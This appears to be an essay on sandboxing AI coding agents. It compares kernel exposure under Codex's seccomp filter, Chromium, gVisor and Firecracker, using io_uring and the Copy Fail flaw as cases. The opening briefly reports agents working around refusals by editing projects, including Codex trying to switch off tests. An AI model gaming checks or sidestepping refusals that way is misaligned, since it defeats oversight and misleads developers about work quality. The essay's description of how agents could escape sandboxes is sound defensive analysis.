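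Cursor has reported that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This comparison measures interruptions rather than harm, and developers who use the sandbox might give their agents different tasks from those who don't. Counting stops also misses cases where an agent works around a refusal by editing the project instead of stopping to ask, as when Codex tried to switch off tests.

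## The kernel interface left open and ways to narrow it beneath the shell

With its network off, Codex leaves 342 system calls open to every program that the agent starts. Three premises make that a problem:

1. The Linux kernel contains flaws that let an ordinary program take control of the machine.
2. Some of these flaws lie behind calls that a shell's filter permits.
3. An agent may run code that exploits them.

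Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted about 3,500 Linux kernel entries in a public vulnerability database for the two years to May 2026. Far fewer would help an attacker on a given laptop, because many such flaws can only crash the machine or affect hardware it doesn't have.

The third premise follows from ordinary development work, because installing a package can run a stranger's code. An exploit can also be very small. *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* (Srnka, 2026) describes a 732-byte Python script that gives its user administrator rights on nearly every Linux system released since 2017.

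The second premise needs evidence about particular flaws, because a filter that permits hundreds of calls might still block the ones attackers use. Sysfilter's vulnerability test suggested that filters can block rarely used calls for almost every program, but can block common calls for fewer than half of programs.

### The record of `io_uring`

Google pays researchers to demonstrate attacks on the Linux kernel. It added this work to its rewards programme in 2020 and raised the top payment from $50,000 in 2021 to $133,000 in August 2022 (Google, 2023). In June 2023, it reported that 60% of the past year's submissions had exploited `io_uring`, the interface for queuing input and output (archived at Openwall, 2023). Google had paid about $1 million for these attacks, out of $1.8 million since the programme began, and every submission that got past its experimental defences used `io_uring`.

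In these figures, the optional `io_uring` interface accounted for more working attacks than the rest of the kernel combined. This doesn't mean that 60% of kernel flaws are in `io_uring`, because researchers who want a reward will return to whatever worked before.

Google disabled `io_uring` in ChromeOS and used Android's system-call filter to block apps from using it. The rules of Google's kernelCTF contest describe a test kernel with `io_uring` turned off. Chromium's renderer filter blocks `io_uring`, and Codex's filter does too when it is in place.

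Blocking `io_uring` should break little development work. Most language runtimes and libraries check which input and output calls are available and use one that works, according to *Applications*, a compatibility guide for gVisor, a sandbox described below. A shell's filter can therefore sometimes block access to a dangerous part of the kernel with little disruption.

### Copy Fail and the filters that would have stopped it

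Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a flaw in AF_ALG, a type of socket that gives programs access to the kernel's encryption functions. According to Docker (2026), any unprivileged program that can create such a socket can change the contents of any file it can read in the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of file contents. Every other process on the machine then gets the altered contents, and an attacker can use this to gain administrator rights.

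Filesystem rules offer little protection against Copy Fail. Bubblewrap's read-only mounts and Landlock's rules block normal writes, but Copy Fail changes a file's cached contents without a normal write. By default, a Codex command can read nearly the whole disk, so nearly every file would be exposed.

Installing updates promptly would not have been enough either. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) gives the dates:

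| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Researchers report the flaw to the Linux security team |
| 1 April | Kernel developers commit a fix |
| 29 April | The researchers disclose the flaw publicly |
| 30 April | A working exploit is public, along with reports of real attacks |

On 27 May, Docker wrote that Ubuntu still had no kernel fix.

The next table shows whether each filter would have blocked AF_ALG sockets. The answers follow from the filters' published rules, not from running the exploit.

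| Filter | AF_ALG sockets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium's renderer | Blocked | It refuses every `socket` call |
| Codex, network off | Blocked | It permits only Unix sockets |
| Codex, network on through the proxy | Blocked | It permits only internet sockets |
| Codex, network on without the proxy | Open | Codex installs no filter |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime | Probably open | Its documented rule covers only Unix sockets |
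| Docker's default before version 29.4.2 | Open | It permitted AF_ALG along with other types |

How precisely a filter restricts the calls it permits can matter more than whether it is an allowlist or a denylist. OpenAI wrote Codex's socket rules to cut off the network, and they happened to stop Copy Fail too. They did so because they permit only listed socket types, even though Codex's filter as a whole is a denylist. Docker's profile is an allowlist of calls, but it permitted `socket` with too many types.

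Docker's first fix shows how hard this can be to correct later. The socket type is a plain integer in `socket`, so version 29.4.2 could refuse AF_ALG there. But 32-bit programs can also create sockets through `socketcall`, an older call that puts the type in memory, where a filter can't read it. A 64-bit program can use it too, by switching to the 32-bit convention. Docker therefore blocked `socketcall`, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including Wine and the command-line version of Steam.

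Version 29.4.3 permitted `socketcall` again. It kept the filter's rule against AF_ALG in `socket` and added AppArmor and SELinux rules, which check the socket's type when the kernel creates it, whichever call the program used. On machines that use neither, programs can still create AF_ALG sockets through `socketcall`. Codex should avoid this problem because it passes the expected processor architecture to its filter library, and a filter that checks the architecture can reject calls made through the 32-bit convention.

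Few programs need AF_ALG. According to an Openwall mailing-list post (2026), iwd, a wireless networking service, is one of the few reasons general-purpose distributions can't disable it. After Copy Fail, the maintainer accepted a change marking AF_ALG as deprecated.

Some flaws are in parts of the kernel that programs need. In October 2026, a researcher used a flaw in the kernel's processor timers (CVE-2026-98260) to gain administrator rights on Ubuntu 26.04. Codex's filter doesn't restrict any timer-related calls, so it probably wouldn't have stopped the attack. The second premise therefore holds. A slightly stricter filter could block `io_uring` and AF_ALG, but a general shell would still expose a great deal of kernel code.

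### Harm that needs no kernel flaw

Even a kernel with no bugs would not stop a hostile script from stealing a private key it can read, deleting the workspace or altering source code that the developer will later publish. On a single-user laptop, administrator rights may give an attacker little more, because the developer's account can already access most of the valuable data.

That is a good reason to deal with files and hosts first. But as developers tighten the rules for both, attackers gain less from ordinary access and more from a kernel flaw, which can defeat the rules altogether. If a sandbox hides the developer's keys and blocks the network, a malicious install script can't steal anything by ordinary means, but an attack like Copy Fail might still succeed. Filesystem rules and a narrow kernel interface therefore complement each other.

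AI also strengthens the case for protecting the kernel. If AI finds flaws faster, attackers will more often have a working exploit before developers have a fix. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's count of Linux kernel flaws can't be used to measure this effect, because it doesn't separate flaws that AI found from others. Their count for May 2025 also rose from 28 to 86 in six weeks as the database added older reports, so even a trend over time is hard to interpret.

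There is better evidence that AI agents can carry out attacks. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite research from the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent's best run completed 22 of 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network. Performance kept improving as the agents used more computing power. The research didn't measure how well agents find kernel flaws, but it weakens the assumption that only a skilled human could attack the kernel from inside a sandbox.

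### One file opened through gVisor

A general shell needs a wide system-call interface, but the host's kernel doesn't have to provide it. gVisor, an open-source sandbox, gives the shell a second kernel, called the Sentry, that runs as an ordinary program. The Sentry handles the shell's system calls, and a short seccomp filter limits the calls the Sentry can make to the host.

gVisor's introduction argues that a filter loose enough for most programs has to expose most of the host kernel. The Sentry instead has its own versions of Linux's system calls, memory management, filesystems and network code. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. When a program calls `getpid` to ask for its process number, the Sentry looks up the answer in its own table and makes no host call at all.

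Opening a file takes more work, because the file is on the host. Suppose a test runner opens `config.json` in the workspace:

1. The test runner makes an `openat` call. By default, gVisor uses seccomp to intercept the call and pass it to the Sentry, so the host kernel never runs its own `openat` code for the test runner.
2. The Sentry reads the path from the test runner's memory and looks it up in the sandbox's own directory tree.
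3. The Sentry asks a separate process, the Gofer, for the file. The Gofer has access to the container's files and works outside the Sentry's restrictions.
4. The Gofer opens the file on the host and sends a descriptor back over a socket.
5. The Sentry records the open file and gives the test runner a descriptor number from its own table.
6. When the test runner calls `read`, the Sentry reads from the host descriptor and copies the data into the test runner's buffer.

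This resembles Chromium's arrangement, with the Sentry in the renderer's place and the Gofer as its broker. It also restores the three conditions that make Chromium's short list work: the host's filter confines one known program, the same people write both the filter and that program, and a broker handles what the program isn't allowed to do itself. The people who write the filter don't need to know what the shell will run. If the agent writes a new program that watches files for changes, the Sentry's inotify code handles its calls, and the host filter stays the same.

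The separation between the Sentry and the Gofer isn't always so strict. gVisor (2019) states that the Sentry "can't even open a file", but according to gVisor's *Security Model*, an option called directfs now lets it open files itself. A trace of a database test in Perot's *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (2024) includes 836 host `openat` calls by the Sentry. Skipping the Gofer reduces messages between processes but gives an attacker who takes over the Sentry more host calls to use.

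A hostile program inside gVisor normally has to take over the Sentry before it can attack the host kernel. It then needs a flaw in the host kernel that it can reach through the Sentry's filter. The Sentry and the host kernel share no code, so the same flaw is unlikely to work against both.

### What gVisor supports, and what it costs

A second kernel has to support what the shell's programs need. gVisor's compatibility table lists 350 system calls, of which 274 are fully or partly supported. Many of the other 76 are alternatives to supported calls. gVisor's developers run the regression tests of Python, Java, Node.js, PHP and Go before each release.

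Several gaps could affect a developer:

- Programs inside the sandbox can't mount ordinary disk filesystems such as ext4 from a device.
- They can't use KVM, the Linux feature that runs virtual machines, so tests that start one will fail.
- gVisor supports only part of iptables, the Linux firewall tool. The developers aim to support enough of it to run Docker.
- Most special hardware doesn't work. NVIDIA graphics processors are an exception, although *Steerability via constraints* (2026), which describes another sandbox for coding agents, calls this support experimental and says that it lags behind new driver versions.

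In one respect, gVisor should suit development tools better than a stricter host filter. A browser's own sandbox needs namespaces, and letting a shell create them normally exposes more of the host kernel. gVisor implements namespaces and seccomp filters itself, so a test suite could use them without that exposure. Whether a particular browser works depends on how complete gVisor's implementations are.

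gVisor's cost is easiest to see in a build. Perot timed a build of Abseil, a C++ library, and estimated how much of the time came from the host's filter on the Sentry. The filter accounted for at most 3.4 seconds, about 3.6% of the total time and 15% of gVisor's overhead. These percentages imply that the build took about 94 seconds in gVisor and 72 seconds without it, a slowdown of roughly 30%. Perot then optimised the filter, which made the whole build about 1% faster.

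Most of the overhead therefore comes from gVisor rather than filtering. The prototype that swaps filters when programs start slowed package compilation by less than 3%, although on a different build and machine. A 30% delay is tolerable for an occasional build, but it adds up when an agent rebuilds the project after every edit. Perot's figures are from 2024, and the overhead varies with the workload and with how gVisor intercepts calls.

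Memory use adds to the overhead. In gVisor, the Sentry maps a program's memory onto its own, and the host then maps the Sentry's memory onto the machine's. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured memory performance for 80 minutes while starting up to seven other programs that competed for memory. Performance under gVisor was lower from the start than for an unconfined program or an ordinary container, and it fell further as the load grew.

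### One file opened through Firecracker

Firecracker also gives the shell a second kernel, but this one is ordinary Linux running in a small virtual machine. Firecracker is a host program that creates the machine and emulates its few devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Firecracker to run agents, starts a new machine for every job, and reports a start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

Suppose the test runner and `config.json` are both inside such a machine:

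1. The test runner calls `openat`, and the machine's own Linux kernel, known as the guest kernel, handles the call.
2. The guest kernel looks for the file on what appears to be a disk. The disk's contents are really a large file on the host, called a disk image.
3. If the guest kernel has the necessary data in its own page cache, it finishes without the host's help.
4. Otherwise, it sends a read request to the virtual disk. The processor leaves the virtual machine and returns control to the host.
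5. Firecracker reads the requested part of the disk image with a host system call and puts the data in the guest's memory.
6. The guest kernel returns a descriptor to the test runner, and a later `read` follows the same route.

The host receives a request for data at a position on the disk, not the path `config.json`. Host rules therefore can't protect one file in the image from a program in the guest. The developer protects a private key by leaving it out of the image.

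With a full Linux kernel in the guest, debuggers, `strace` and browser sandboxes can work much as they do on an ordinary machine. In the memory test, competing programs didn't slow Firecracker down, because after start-up the guest kernel could reuse the memory it already had without requesting more from the host. However, the host has to set memory aside for each virtual machine, whereas gVisor can request and release it as needed.

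A virtual machine can protect the host from Copy Fail without protecting the guest. Andronchik and Lokhmakov explain that a flaw of this kind affects an ordinary container directly, affects a virtual machine only through its guest kernel, and hardly affects gVisor. In Firecracker, a hostile script could take over an unpatched guest and everything in it. But the guest has its own page cache, so the script couldn't use Copy Fail to alter the host's cached files.

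Virtual machines also have flaws. In 2026, Firecracker's developers disclosed one in the code for a virtual device and another in the tool that confines Firecracker. The first let a guest corrupt Firecracker's memory, and the second could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published attack that used either to take full control of a host. If an attacker did take over Firecracker, its system-call filter would still limit which calls the attacker could make to the host kernel.

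### Host calls in each design

Andronchik and Lokhmakov read the filters on running copies of gVisor and Firecracker. They also recorded which host system calls each made during Python runs that loaded two data-analysis libraries.

| Design | Program that the host filter confines | Host calls permitted | Different host calls recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, network off | The shell and everything it starts | 342 | Not measured |
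| Chromium | The renderer | 106 | Not measured |
| gVisor | The Sentry | 84 | 41 |
| Firecracker | Firecracker | 55 | 13 |

Both gVisor and Firecracker can run a general shell while permitting fewer host calls than a browser renderer's filter does. The shell's programs can still make hundreds of different calls, but a second kernel handles them.

The number of permitted calls is only a rough guide to risk. Firecracker controls its virtual machine through `ioctl` requests to KVM, so one permitted call gives access to a lot of kernel code. gVisor's developers note that emulating hardware inside the kernel can be more complex than handling a simple system call. gVisor's count also leaves out the Gofer, which has more access to files than the Sentry.

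Not every sandbox of this type has a short filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no filter on any thread of microsandbox, another product based on small virtual machines. A third such product, Arrakis, had filters on 32 of its 33 threads. Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, ran them in a privileged mode that disables Docker's default filter. A developer who chooses a sandbox for its narrow host interface needs to check how the product configures that interface.

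### Files and hosts still need rules

Even with a second kernel, the sandbox's settings determine what the shell can access. gVisor's developers warn that an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program still has whatever access those settings allow. By default, gVisor's quick test command, `runsc do`, lets the sandboxed program read the host's entire filesystem, so a hostile script run that way could read the user's private keys without attacking either kernel.

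Anthropic gives similar warnings about every kind of sandbox, including virtual machines. An agent with network access can leak any data it can read. If it can write to the project, it can change code that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. For example, a malicious git hook is equally dangerous whether the agent wrote it in a virtual machine or under bubblewrap.

These designs do simplify some rules. A virtual machine can start with only the project and its tools, so nobody has to list the files to hide. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs agents in small virtual machines, gives each machine its own Docker daemon, so tests can start containers without access to the host's daemon.

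The path from the virtual machine back to the host also needs protection. *Tracekit Box* keeps the agent's login credentials outside the virtual machine but still lets the agent use them. When the agent changes project files, the system allows or blocks writing each one to the host. This could stop an agent from adding a git hook, but it can't detect whether a permitted change to the source code is harmful.

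### Why local agents use the host's kernel

When OpenAI designed its sandbox for Windows, it considered Windows Sandbox, a small virtual machine that deletes its contents when it closes. Wiesen expected it to provide much stronger isolation than AppContainer and run a wider range of software. But OpenAI wanted Codex to work on "the user's actual checkout, tools, and environment", and a separate Windows desktop would have needed its own set-up and a way to exchange files with the host. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox, so many users couldn't have run it.

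The problem of direct access also arises outside Windows. A project may need several compiler versions, a large store of downloaded packages, a local database and private settings, all on the developer's machine. The developer also expects to see the agent's edits immediately in an open editor. Bubblewrap can make the existing tools and files available with a few mounts. Firecracker doesn't support virtio-fs, a common way to share a host directory with a virtual machine, so the developer has to copy the project into the guest or add another way to keep the two copies in sync. gVisor can use host directories through the Gofer, but its second kernel then adds overhead to the build.

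Some developers can't easily use either system. Firecracker requires KVM, which may not be available inside a virtual machine. gVisor needs administrator rights to set up its network, but not to run a sandbox without one. On a Mac, a Linux guest can't run the Mac version of a compiler or test an ordinary Mac application.

Start-up time is another common objection. Wang and Zheng put it at about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, compared with 6 for Sandlock. But Perot describes gVisor as starting much faster than a virtual machine, so which one starts faster probably depends on the set-up. At 100 milliseconds each, starting a virtual machine for every command would add three seconds over 30 commands.

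The agent can avoid that delay by starting one virtual machine at the beginning of a session and running every command inside it. A hostile install script could then interfere with later commands in the same guest, but the host would still be protected. Start-up time is therefore a weaker reason to avoid a virtual machine than the work of reproducing the developer's environment.

That work is smaller when the environment already exists as an image. Many organisations keep container images for their build servers, and Anthropic says that running Claude Code in a custom container is the most common choice for organisations with such systems. Turning such an image into a virtual machine or running it under gVisor still takes effort, but nobody has to reconstruct the environment on one person's laptop.

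Cloud agents avoid most of the conflict because they don't run on the developer's machine. Anthropic runs each cloud session in a virtual machine and keeps the user's GitHub token outside it, while a proxy gives the session more limited credentials for the repository. The session has no direct access to the developer's local files and tools, but the agent can run a general shell without sharing the kernel of the developer's machine.

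A local developer can also combine the two approaches by running Claude Code's command sandbox inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine protects the host's kernel, and the inner sandbox limits which of the guest's files and which network hosts each command can reach.
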